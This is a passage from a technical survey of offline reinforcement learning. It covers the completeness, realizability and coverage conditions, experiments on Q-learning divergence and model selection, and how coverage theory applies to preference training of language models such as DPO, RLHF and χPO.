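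Uehara, Kallus and colleagues bounded the loss in proportion to the policy error, which shrinks as n^(−1/4) in their analysis. Liu, Snyder and Wei proved that the regularized loss is at most of the order of the squared policy error, or 1/√n, so reaching a loss of ε takes on the order of ε^(−2) samples instead of ε^(−4). However, the older rate applies to ordinary reward and the newer one to regularized return. The newer bound also contains a factor of about H⁴/α² when α is small. If α shrinks in proportion to ε so that the policy can compete with the unregularized optimum, that factor raises the sample requirement to about ε^(−6).

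Regularization does not contradict the 2026 lower bound. The data-collecting policy always ends with the safe action z. If it is also the reference policy, the penalty for any other final action is infinite. The regularized Q-function then gives the two hidden groups different values, so the class of four functions is no longer realizable.

The combination of regularization, completeness and partial coverage matters in practice because it matches the setting of conservative Q-learning (CQL), a widely used algorithm that penalizes high values for actions outside the data. Liu, Snyder and Wei proved the first sample guarantee for CQL with general function classes. Earlier analyses applied only to problems small enough for a table with a separate value for each state and action.

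### Is a density ratio easier to secure than completeness?

One argument for density ratios is that realizability requires W to contain only one function, the density ratio itself. Adding functions to W preserves realizability, though it increases ln|W|, so a designer who is unsure can add more candidates, as in supervised learning. Adding functions to F can break completeness, because completeness is a condition on every function in F. In the two-state example, the density ratio is a pair of numbers, while no bounded class of the given linear form is complete unless it contains only zero.

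An approximate ratio can also be enough. Chen and Jiang's 2022 analysis requires only some w in W that, when used to weight the data, gives every function in F nearly the same average Bellman error as under the optimal policy. Such a w can exist even if the true ratio is infinite at some state-action pairs.

Unlike completeness, a density ratio depends on the data distribution μ as well as the environment. If a hospital changes its treatment guidelines, Q* stays the same for the same patients and treatments, but the ratio between an optimal policy's visits and the new records changes. A class W that worked for the old records may therefore fail for the new ones.

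Known structure often helps more with completeness than with modeling density ratios. In a low-rank MDP with linear rewards, knowing the features φ(s,a) is enough to build a complete class. It is not enough for density ratios, because visit probabilities after the first step are linear in the other factor, ψ(s'), which the learner usually doesn't know, and the ratio also involves the data distribution μ. A realizable set of models also gives completeness without a further assumption, but the models do not determine μ, so they do not yield density ratios.

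Using density ratios also does not make the hard families easy to learn. Zhan and colleagues note that a realizable W would be too large in Foster and colleagues' construction. It would also be too large in the 2026 family, because the optimal policy's ratio is 2 on group B and 0 on group A, so W would need a different function for every possible division into groups.

Density ratios therefore look preferable when the learner can model the data distribution well but has no reason to believe its value class is closed under the Bellman operator. Completeness looks preferable when the features come from known dynamics or when the same value class must serve many datasets. If coverage is partial and the class is meant to contain Q*, either assumption alone addresses only the estimation error, and the learner still needs a gap, curvature or a regularizer to choose a safe policy.

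## Experiments: how the conditions show up in trained systems

The counterexamples of the 1990s have a few states and a few weights. Deep Q-learning also combines function approximation, targets built from the learner's own estimates, and data from other policies, but on a large scale. Sutton and Barto call this combination the "deadly triad", yet DQN learned to play many Atari games with it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) measured how often such systems diverge.

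"Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad" (van Hasselt et al., 2018) trained variants of DQN on 57 Atari games with 336 combinations of settings, running each combination three times per game. Rewards lay between −1 and 1 and γ was 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100 in magnitude. The paper called any estimate beyond that bound soft divergence.

No run's estimates grew without bound, but soft divergence occurred in 61% of the runs with plain Q-learning, which computes its targets with the same network that it is updating. Estimates often rose above a million and later fell back below 100. Runs with unrealistic values tended to play worse. Three settings changed how often plain Q-learning showed soft divergence:

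| Change | Runs with soft divergence |
|---|---|
| Targets with 10 steps of recorded rewards instead of 1 | 94% → 21% |
| Larger instead of small networks | 53% → 67% |
| Strong instead of no priority for samples with large errors | 52% → 77% |

Double Q-learning was much more stable, with soft divergence in about 10% of its runs, whatever the network size. It computes targets with the help of a second network, a copy that is updated only occasionally, and corrects a tendency to overestimate the value of the best action.

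van Hasselt and colleagues reproduced the pattern of growth and recovery by adding a second weight u to Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's two-state example, so that the states have the values w(1 + u) and w(2 + u). TD learning then converges to the correct values after an initial rise. With the extra weight, the class can come arbitrarily close to any pair of values, so it is nearly complete, which the original class is not.

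The Atari agents collected new data as they learned, so these runs were not offline. The experiment measured only the size of the estimates, and an estimate can stay below 100 and still be wrong. Nobody knows how close these networks were to satisfying completeness.

### Why larger networks help

In *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms*, Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2019) used eight environments small enough to calculate Q* exactly. They removed all sampling noise by running FQI with exact Bellman updates on every state-action pair, and they varied the size of a two-layer network.

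For each network, they compared the error of FQI's final function with the error of the best approximation to Q* that the network could represent. The gap between these errors measures the harm done by repeated regression rather than by a failure of realizability. It was often large for small networks and shrank as the networks grew. Only 0.9% of runs diverged across all their experiments with function approximation.

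Fu and colleagues describe the gap as roughly the inherent Bellman error. However, that error depends on the worst function in the class, while the gap depends only on the functions that FQI passes through. The experiment therefore supports the idea that a class must represent the intermediate functions as well as Q*, but it does not show that any of the networks was complete.

These results are consistent with the fact that enlarging a class can break completeness, because in a small environment a large network comes close to the class of all functions, which is complete. Larger networks should need more data, and Fu and colleagues did find overfitting when they used samples. Larger networks still earned higher returns, because the reduction in bias outweighed the overfitting.

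Their results also differ from those on Atari, where larger networks made plain Q-learning less stable. This may be because FQI solves each regression before it changes the targets, while Q-learning takes one small step at a time. Baird's example shows that small steps can diverge even with a complete class. In both studies, however, larger networks performed better at the task.

Fu and colleagues also varied the weight of each state-action pair in the regression. With exact updates, weights spread broadly over states and actions gave the highest returns. This agrees with the theory, where a broad data distribution keeps the largest density ratio small. But this test included every pair, so it provides little evidence about missing data. The ranking changed when they used samples from a buffer of past experience. With 16 units per layer, uniform weights gave 0.19 of the expert's return, while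 weights based on the current policy's visits gave 0.45.

### More data, larger errors

Wang, Salakhutdinov and colleagues (2021), in *Instabilities of Offline RL with Pre-Trained Neural Representation*, tested offline evaluation on six standard control tasks. They trained an agent online and used its final policy as the one to evaluate. For features, they gave a linear function class the last hidden layer of the agent's value network. They collected a million samples with the final policy and added samples from other policies.

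If the class were complete, the added data should do little harm. Adding two million random samples reduces any state-action pair's share of the data by at most a factor of three, so the concentrability coefficient C can at most triple. The number of samples n also triples, and the error bounds for FQE under completeness depend on C/n, so they would not get worse.

In the experiments, the errors usually grew. The table gives the root mean squared error of LSTD, averaged over five repetitions. The true values averaged about 321 for Hopper and 337 for Walker2d, two simulated walking robots.

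| Random samples added | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 | 13.9 |
| 0.5 million | 9.4 | 32.7 |
| 1 million | 13.2 | 45.6 |
| 2 million | 16.9 | 67.8 |

FQE was also sensitive to added data, and in some cases its error grew exponentially with the number of rounds. In another test, Wang and colleagues added a million samples from one of four weaker policies and checked whether FQE's estimates could distinguish the better policy from the weaker one. In 19 of 24 cases, the error in the better policy's estimated value exceeded the true difference in value between the two policies. In nine cases the error was above 1,000. For these results, they chose the best regularization strength in hindsight, which an offline learner could not do.

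Liu, Agarwal and colleagues suggested in 2020 that divergence in practice is probably due to a failure of concentrability. That cannot be the whole explanation here, because adding a million samples to a dataset of a million can at most double the concentrability coefficient C.

The experiment cannot distinguish a lack of completeness from a lack of realizability in the function class. The features came from a network trained to predict the values of states that the agent visited while learning. The true values may be nearly linear in these features on those states but not on the states that a random policy visits.

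In a simulation in the same paper, Wang and colleagues drew 100 features at random for each data point and its successor, and set the rewards so that a linear function gave every value exactly. Transitions and rewards had no noise, and the data covered every feature direction. With γ = 0.99, FQE's error still grew exponentially over 100 rounds, though more slowly with 200 data points than with 100. Realizability holds by construction and the data provide coverage, so the missing condition is completeness.

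The control experiments also show only that FQE and LSTD failed with these features, not that the data were inadequate. At least a third of the samples always came from the evaluated policy, and Wang and colleagues point out that importance sampling with the correct weights would have worked.

### Training features to be nearly complete

If features learned for prediction are not good enough, one could train a network to produce features that satisfy completeness. Chang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Bellman Complete Representations for Offline Policy Evaluation*, do this with a method called BCRL. It relies on the fact that a linear class is complete, apart from limits on the size of the weights, when there are a matrix M and a vector ρ such that

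Mφ(s,a) = γ · E[φ(s',a')] and ρ·φ(s,a) = r(s,a),

where the evaluated policy π chooses a'. In other words, the current features must predict both the reward and the next features linearly. BCRL trains φ, M and ρ together to reduce the errors in these two equations.

This objective alone can favor uninformative features, such as one that is always zero and so predicts its own next value perfectly. BCRL therefore also rewards features whose covariance matrix on the data has a large determinant, which improves coverage of the feature directions.

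Chang and colleagues tested BCRL on four simulated control tasks with camera images as input. The data were 100,000 samples from a policy that performed about a quarter as well as the one being evaluated. They ran linear FQE on BCRL's features and on those of two popular methods, CURL and SPR, which are not designed for completeness. BCRL's features gave more accurate estimates, and the errors with CURL and SPR sometimes grew exponentially with the number of rounds.

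To separate completeness from coverage, Chang and colleagues added 100,000 samples from the evaluated policy, which keeps the density ratio at most 2, and left out BCRL's coverage term. The errors with CURL and SPR still grew very large, so poor coverage was not the only cause. They also removed each part of BCRL's objective in turn. Removing the coverage term made the estimates worse on a running task, and removing the completeness term made them worse on a task in which a robot finger turns an object, even though the coverage term was still in place.

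These are the most direct experiments on the two conditions, but each ablation result comes from one task. A low training loss shows only that the equations nearly hold on the recorded data, not on states missing from it. FQE with an ordinary neural network not trained for completeness was also about as accurate as BCRL at estimating returns from the start of an episode, though BCRL was better at evaluating states from later in the episode.

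### A billion transitions and a long horizon

Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) asked in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* whether much more data would be enough. They used four difficult simulated robot tasks, including moving eight cubes, and datasets of up to a billion transitions, about a thousand times the usual size. To remove other difficulties, they gave the learner the exact state instead of images and excluded goals that seemed to require generalization beyond the data.

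None of four standard offline methods solved all the tasks, and all four failed completely on the task with eight cubes. Performance often leveled off far below 100% success. Using networks with 591 million parameters, up to 35 times larger than before, improved performance on some tasks but was not enough to master any of them.

Park and colleagues argue that coverage was sufficient, because the standard methods solved versions of the problem with fewer objects using data from the same scripted policy. This evidence is only indirect, since the same script could cover the larger problem much less well. If each cube could be in ten places, two cubes would have 100 arrangements and eight would have 100 million.

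They therefore studied the horizon separately in a combination lock, a problem with known values and full coverage. The lock has H states in a row. In each state, one action moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. The reward is −1 per step until the agent reaches the end. They compared ordinary DQN, whose targets add one recorded reward to an estimated value, with a version whose targets add 64 recorded rewards to an estimated value.

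As H rose from 256 to 4,096, the performance of one-step DQN fell faster than that of the other version. Both versions fitted their own targets about equally well, but the one-step version's value estimates were much further from Q*, and its errors were larger in states further from the end. A larger network or a lower learning rate helped little or not at all.

This agrees with the proofs for FQI, in which small regression errors add up over the rounds. If each of 4,096 successive estimates adds an error of 0.01 in the same direction, the total is about 41. With 64-step targets, only 64 such errors add up, and the total is 0.64. Exact completeness would not prevent this, since it ensures only that the class contains a correct answer to each regression, not that training finds it.

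Shortening the horizon also helped on the robot tasks. Using several recorded rewards in each target improved one of the standard methods on many tasks without changing the network size. Only Park and colleagues' own method, SHARSA, which chooses intermediate goals as well as looking several steps ahead, achieved more than trivial success on all four. It still did not reach 100% on every task.

Park and colleagues say that these methods assume nearly optimal behavior within short segments. A target with 64 recorded rewards reflects the actions in the data, so it can undervalue a state from which the recorded policy acted badly. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that learning from fixed-length segments can make good and bad policies indistinguishable, even in simple deterministic problems with unlimited data. For instance, a learner that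 judges actions only by the rewards within five steps cannot detect a difference that first appears in the sixth.

### Choosing among trained value functions

People train several networks with different settings and must then choose one. Wang and colleagues point out that researchers who publish offline methods often tune these settings by running the resulting policies in the environment. The performance they report can therefore depend on information that isn't in the dataset.

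BVFT, the tournament that compares two candidates at a time, uses only the dataset. *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) used it to choose among policies trained on Atari games and on the Taxi problem. In two of the Atari games, the experimenters varied how often the data-collecting policy took a random action instead of the expert's. BVFT's performance hardly depended on this, although its guarantee requires the data to include every action. Choosing among a few trained policies may be easier than the worst case in the theorem, and the frequency of random actions does not measure C.

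In *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) designed a more controlled test. They created versions of the Hopper simulator with 15 different strengths of gravity or 15 levels of noise. One version served as the real environment and produced 3,200 transitions. Each version also supplied a candidate value function, computed by simulating 128 trajectories from each relevant state-action pair, so no result depended on whether FQE had converged. The task was to select the candidate that best predicted a policy's return in the real environment. In the main experiments, the real environment's value function was among the candidates, so realizability held by design.

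They also proposed a selector called LSTD-Tournament. It scores a candidate Qᵢ by the largest absolute value, over all candidates Qₖ, of the average of

Qₖ(s,a) · (Qᵢ(s,a) − r − γQᵢ(s',π)),

where Qᵢ(s',π) is the average value of the policy's next action. The correct function scores zero apart from sampling noise. Because the selector doesn't square the sampled target, it avoids the variance term that misleads the naive squared loss. Its error guarantee needs a number of samples proportional to 1/ε², compared with 1/ε⁴ for BVFT, but the matrix in the LSTD equation for each pair of candidates must be safely invertible.

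LSTD-Tournament was the most reliable selector across the tested environments. BVFT mostly made the same choices as the naive squared loss, probably because 3,200 transitions were too few for its grouping step. If every group contains a single transition, each group's average target is that transition's target, and the two scores are identical.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues varied coverage directly in one experiment by mixing data from the evaluated policy with data from a very different policy. As the theory predicts, most selectors became less accurate when the evaluated policy's share of the data fell. The experiment used one evaluated policy in one simulator and did not vary completeness.

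Requiring an invertible matrix is a weakness when candidates are very similar, as they often are when they come from slightly different settings. *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* (van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus, 2026) addresses this by multiplying each candidate's Bellman gap by its difference from another candidate and subtracting a penalty. If the other candidate is correct, that difference equals the first candidate's error.

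In the earlier example with states s, x and y, the wrong function differs from the true values by 0 at s, −0.25 at x and 0.25 at y, and its Bellman errors are the same three numbers. Multiplying the difference by the Bellman error at each state and adding the products gives 0.125 for the wrong function and zero for the true one, whereas the naive squared loss was lower for the wrong function.

This method can work with nearly identical candidates, but it needs a different condition on how the Bellman operator acts on their differences. A version that reweights the data avoids that condition but requires estimated density ratios. On Hopper, the unweighted method was often more accurate than LSTD-Tournament, and on a second benchmark, DeepOPE, the two performed about equally well.

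Every selector needs some condition of this kind. In Foster and colleagues' family of problems with full coverage, there are only two candidate functions, and each one's Bellman gap averages to zero when multiplied by either candidate or by their difference. The LSTD matrix is then singular, and the two functions get the same score.

### Checking the conditions from the data

A learner can compute some forms of coverage from its data. The covariance matrix of the features depends only on recorded state-action pairs, so Chang and colleagues could plot its singular values. For a linear class and a given policy, the learner can also estimate the matrix that determines whether FQE is stable or LSTD has a unique solution. This additionally requires only the recorded next states and the policy's actions there. But the learner can't tell from either calculation whether the class is complete or realizable.

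Concentrability is harder to check because it depends on which states a policy would visit. Suppose a dataset contains five records of a rare treatment, all followed by familiar patient states. Even if the treatment led to an unrecorded complication 20% of the time, there would be a 33% chance that none of the five cases included it. A policy that always chose this treatment would then often reach states without data, and the learner could not tell this from the records. To verify all-policy coverage, the learner would have to rule out such gaps for every policy. Liu, Agarwal and colleagues call the condition hard to verify for this reason.

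Estimating the density ratio does not remove the need for coverage, because the guarantees for methods such as FORE assume that the ratio is bounded, which is itself a coverage condition.

Completeness concerns Tf, which may lie outside F and which the learner sees only through noisy samples, but the learner can still use data to show that completeness fails. It can fix a candidate f, compute its regression targets, and check on held-out data whether a richer class fits them better than F does. In the one-state problem, the class with (0, 0) and (9, 10) fails this test because its best fit to the zero function's targets has a mean squared error of 0.5, while an unrestricted function fits them perfectly.

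The opposite result proves little, because the richer class may not contain Tf either. In Foster and colleagues' family, no ordinary regression would find the hidden subset of states on which Tf depends, so the incomplete class would pass the test. A full check would have to cover every f in the class. A learner that runs FQE could still test the functions that appear in its own rounds.

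## Deterministic transitions and language models

The lower bounds with full coverage do not apply when the current state and action determine the next state. As Foster and colleagues noted, minimizing the naive squared loss then succeeds with realizability and concentrability alone, because the transitions add no variance term to the loss. Random rewards add the same amount to every candidate's loss, so they do not change which candidate minimizes it.

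A chain of three states shows how this differs from FQI. In each state, "stop" gives a reward of 0.5 and ends the episode. "Go" gives no reward and leads to the next state, except in the third state, where it gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Rewards are not discounted, and the data contain all six state-action pairs equally often. Q* is 1 for "go" and 0.5 for "stop" in every state. The function class contains only Q* and a function f, which is 0.4 for "go" and 0.5 for "stop" in every state.

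If FQI starts from f, its targets for going are 0.5 in the first two states and 1 in the third. Neither f nor Q* matches all six targets, so the class is incomplete. The squared distances from the targets add up to 0.38 for f and 0.5 for Q*, so FQI keeps f. Its policy then stops immediately and earns 0.5 instead of 1. The naive loss instead compares each candidate with targets computed from that candidate. This loss totals 0.38 for f and 0 for Q*, so minimizing it selects Q*.

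Coverage is still necessary with deterministic transitions. Suppose the data never include going in the third state. A candidate that values going at 0 there and at 0.5 in the first two states also has zero loss, so the learner cannot rule it out. Chen and Jiang's tree is also deterministic, and no dataset can cover it well.

### Text as a deterministic process

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. If the state is the prompt plus the text so far and the action is the next token, each action has a known result. The model may choose tokens at random, but this randomness is in the policy, not the environment.

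*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) treats a whole answer as a single action. In this one-step problem, Tf is the reward function for every f, so completeness requires only realizability.

The dataset consists of prompts with answers that people have scored or compared. The answers often come from the reference model, which is the model before this stage of training. Its output distribution then determines the coverage, since the data contain little about answers it rarely generates.

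Coverage is harder for text than for a maze, because two different sequences of tokens never lead to the same state. Jiang and Xie note that when the state is the whole history, the density ratio is the product of ratios used in importance sampling. If a policy gives each of 20 tokens twice the probability that the reference model does, the ratio for the whole answer is about a million. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 possible answers of ten tokens, so the reference model must give some of them a probability of about 10^−47 or less. Covering every policy is therefore unrealistic without further structure.

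### The coverage coefficient of an answer policy

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, define the coverage coefficient of a policy π as

C^π = the average of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over prompts x and answers y that π writes,

where π_ref is the reference model. This is an average density ratio, so it is never larger than the maximum ratio in the earlier definition.

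Suppose that for some prompt the reference model writes a good answer 5% of the time, a mediocre one 94.9% of the time and nonsense 0.1% of the time. The policy that always writes the good answer has a coefficient of 1/0.05 = 20. A policy that writes the good answer 60% of the time and the mediocre one otherwise has a coefficient of about 7.4. The policy that always writes nonsense has a coefficient of 1,000, the largest of any policy.

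A dataset of 2,000 answers would contain about 100 good ones but only about two pieces of nonsense. A reward model trained on it could easily overrate nonsense. A policy trained to maximize the estimated reward could then get worse as its estimated reward rises, which researchers call overoptimization.

### What two common methods require

Both methods that Song and colleagues compare learn from pairs of answers. They assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which people prefer answer a to answer b with probability

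exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))).

A reward difference of 1 thus means that people prefer the better answer 73% of the time.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first fits a reward model to the comparisons. It then samples new answers from the policy and trains the policy to increase the estimated reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. The KL divergence is the average of ln(π/π_ref) over the policy's answers. Song and colleagues call this method online because it uses new answers, although it collects no new human judgments. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is fully offline. It treats β · ln(π/π_ref) as the reward and fits the policy directly to the recorded comparisons.

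Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs global coverage, meaning a bound on π/π_ref for every policy and answer. Without it, DPO can produce a policy whose regularized return is minus infinity, even if its implied rewards are accurate on the data. Suppose the reference model writes two equally good answers half the time each and never writes a third. A policy could write the first two 45% of the time each and the third 10% of the time. DPO's loss would be the same for this policy as for the reference model, because it depends only on the difference between the log ratios of the two recorded answers. But the KL divergence would be infinite, and so the regularized return would be minus infinity.

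This shows only that DPO may return such a policy. The infinite loss also comes from the KL penalty, so the third answer need not be bad. Real language models usually give every answer some probability, so the ratios are finite but may be enormous.

RLHF needs a weaker condition. If the reward model's outputs lie between −R′ and R′, the trained policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is at most 2R′/β, so the data only have to cover policies within that limit. The loss is then at most of order C√e, where C is the largest ratio for those policies and e is the reward model's mean squared error on the data. DPO's bound has the same form but uses the largest ratio for all policies.

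The weaker condition can still be hard to meet. With R′ = 1 and β = 0.5, the limit on KL divergence is 4. In the example with three kinds of answer, this excludes the policy that always writes nonsense, whose KL divergence is 6.9. But a policy that writes nonsense 40% of the time and the mediocre answer otherwise has a KL divergence of 2.1, which is within the limit, even though its ratio for nonsense is 400.

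Song and colleagues also tested HyPO, a hybrid method that adds a KL penalty to DPO and computes it on fresh, unlabeled answers. They trained two small models to write summaries and used GPT-4 as the judge. For the model with 1.4 billion parameters, HyPO had a higher win rate than DPO (46.4% versus 42.2%) and a lower KL divergence (27.1 versus 44.9). For the model with 2.8 billion, the win rate rose from 44.4% to 50.5% and the KL divergence fell from 69.0 to 49.0. RLHF with a standard algorithm still had a higher win rate than HyPO. The experiment supports using fresh answers to control the KL divergence, but it did not vary the coverage of the data.

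A structured function class can make up for missing data. Song and colleagues give an example with linear features in which DPO raises the probability of the best answer, even though the dataset does not contain it, and lowers the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the data. Without such structure, DPO may raise the probability of a bad answer.

### A penalty that matches the coverage coefficient

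In the example, the KL divergence ranks the two policies in the wrong order. It is 3.0 for the policy that always writes the good answer and 2.1 for the one that writes nonsense 40% of the time, so by this measure the second policy is closer to the reference model. But the second policy's coverage coefficient is 160, compared with 20 for the first.

Huang and colleagues therefore use the χ²-divergence, which equals the coverage coefficient up to a constant shift and scale. If a reward model has a root mean squared error of e on the reference model's answers, its average error on a policy's answers is at most √(C^π) · e. For any β above zero,

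√(C^π) · e ≤ β · C^π + e²/(4β).

Subtracting β · C^π from the estimated reward therefore gives a lower bound on the true reward, up to a constant that is the same for all policies, so the penalty is a form of pessimism. With e = 0.1, the possible error is about 0.45 for the policy that always writes the good answer and 1.3 for the one that often writes nonsense.

χPO changes one line of DPO, replacing ln z in the implied reward with z + ln z, where z = π/π_ref. This corresponds to penalizing both the KL and χ² divergences. It also clips extreme reward differences. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and β = 0.1, a KL penalty alone lets the best regularized policy raise an answer's probability by a factor of up to about e^10, or 22,000. With both penalties, the limit is on the order of 1 + 1/β, or 11.

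The guarantee assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the policy class contains the best policy under the combined penalty, and that the differences between implied rewards are at most V. If rewards range from 0 to R, χPO comes within ε of a comparator policy with a number of comparisons of order

V² · e^(4R) · C · ln(|Π|/δ) / ε²,

where C is the comparator's coefficient and |Π| is the number of policies in the class. With R = 1, V = 2, C = 20, a million policies, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, this is about 7.3 million, up to a constant factor. A method that needs coverage of every policy would have to use C = 1,000 in the example, which is 50 times as large.

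The factor e^(4R) comes from the preference model. If two answers differ in reward by 5, people prefer the worse one less than 1% of the time, so it is hard to estimate the exact size of the difference from comparisons. The bound also requires choosing β based on the comparator's coefficient, which the learner doesn't know. Choosing β without it gives a bound with C² in place of C.

Huang and colleagues also show that partial coverage, where the data covers only one good policy, is not enough for more general preferences, which may be circular, with people preferring a to b, b to c and c to a. The goal is then an equilibrium between competing policies. This resembles two-player games, for which Jiang and Xie say the data must also cover one player's deviations while the other keeps to the equilibrium.

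### Does pre-training provide coverage?

These guarantees take the reference model's coverage as given. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, ask when pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token of a large body of text, produces a model with good coverage. They define the coverage profile as

Cov_N = the probability that an answer y drawn from π satisfies π(y|x)/π̂(y|x) ≥ N,

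where π̂ is the trained model and π is a target distribution, such as the pre-training data or a policy that solves a task. The model plays the role that the data distribution plays elsewhere in offline reinforcement learning.

The profile determines how well Best-of-N sampling works, which draws several answers from the model and keeps the one with the highest reward. When the number of draws is proportional to N, the method falls short of the target policy by an amount of order Cov_N. In the earlier example, the good answer has a ratio of 20, and the draws include it with probability 64% after 20 draws and 95% after 60.

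Pre-training reduces cross-entropy, which differs from the KL divergence between the data and the model only by a constant. A low KL divergence guarantees good coverage, since Cov_N is at most KL/ln(N/e). But the divergence over whole answers usually grows with their length. If the divergence is 10, this bound guarantees that Cov_N is at most 0.1 only when N is at least about 10^44.

Chen and colleagues prove that coverage can be far better than this bound suggests. If the model class is finite and contains the data distribution, maximum likelihood gives a Cov_N of at most order ln(|Π|/δ)/n, with no separate dependence on the length of the answers. For example, an answer with probability 1/1,000 has a 61% chance of never appearing in 500 samples. If it doesn't appear, a model that copies the observed frequencies gives it probability zero, which makes the KL divergence infinite but adds only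 0.001 to Cov_N.

They also trained small transformers to find paths through graphs. The correct path followed one rule in 90% of the graphs and the opposite rule in the other 10%, and nothing in the input showed which rule applied. A model that gives both rules equal probability has a KL divergence of about 0.69 and needs a few draws to find the correct path in any graph. If it instead follows the common rule 90% of the time, the divergence falls to about 0.33, but the rarer graphs take about ten draws on average. In the experiment, the KL divergence kept falling during training while coverage first improved and then worsened. For large N, coverage predicted the success of Best-of-N better than the KL divergence did.

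Researchers usually cannot compute the coverage profile of a real model, because it depends on the unknown probabilities of the data distribution. They can if the model was trained to imitate another model whose probabilities are available. Chen and colleagues also propose choosing among saved versions of a model with a tournament that scores each version by how often another version assigns a recorded answer at least N times as much probability. In the graph experiment, the tournament selected better versions than choosing the one with the lowest KL divergence.

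Requiring coverage of whole answers can also demand more than a task needs. If many chains of reasoning lead to the same correct result, the model may rarely write any particular chain and still often reach that result. Chen and colleagues prove that coverage is necessary for Best-of-N, but they say the minimal conditions for reinforcement learning after pre-training are unclear.

### Tools and users

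Transitions are no longer deterministic when a language model calls a search engine or talks with a user, because the next state includes a reply that the model did not write. If replies are random, the variance term returns, and minimizing the naive squared loss can again select wrong values. A learner that can repeat a search from the same point could use double sampling, but a recorded conversation contains only one user reply at each point.

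The learner can still assign a reward to a whole transcript, but the density ratios for the model's messages then multiply, as in importance sampling. If the ratio is 20 for each message, the product is 3.2 million after five turns.

Users also have knowledge and intentions that the transcript does not show. The learner can treat the whole conversation as the state, but Jiang and Xie explain that doing this in partially observed problems loses the advantage that value functions have over importance sampling. Researchers have only recently begun to study guarantees for such problems with general function classes, and their work suggests that these problems need different kinds of coverage.
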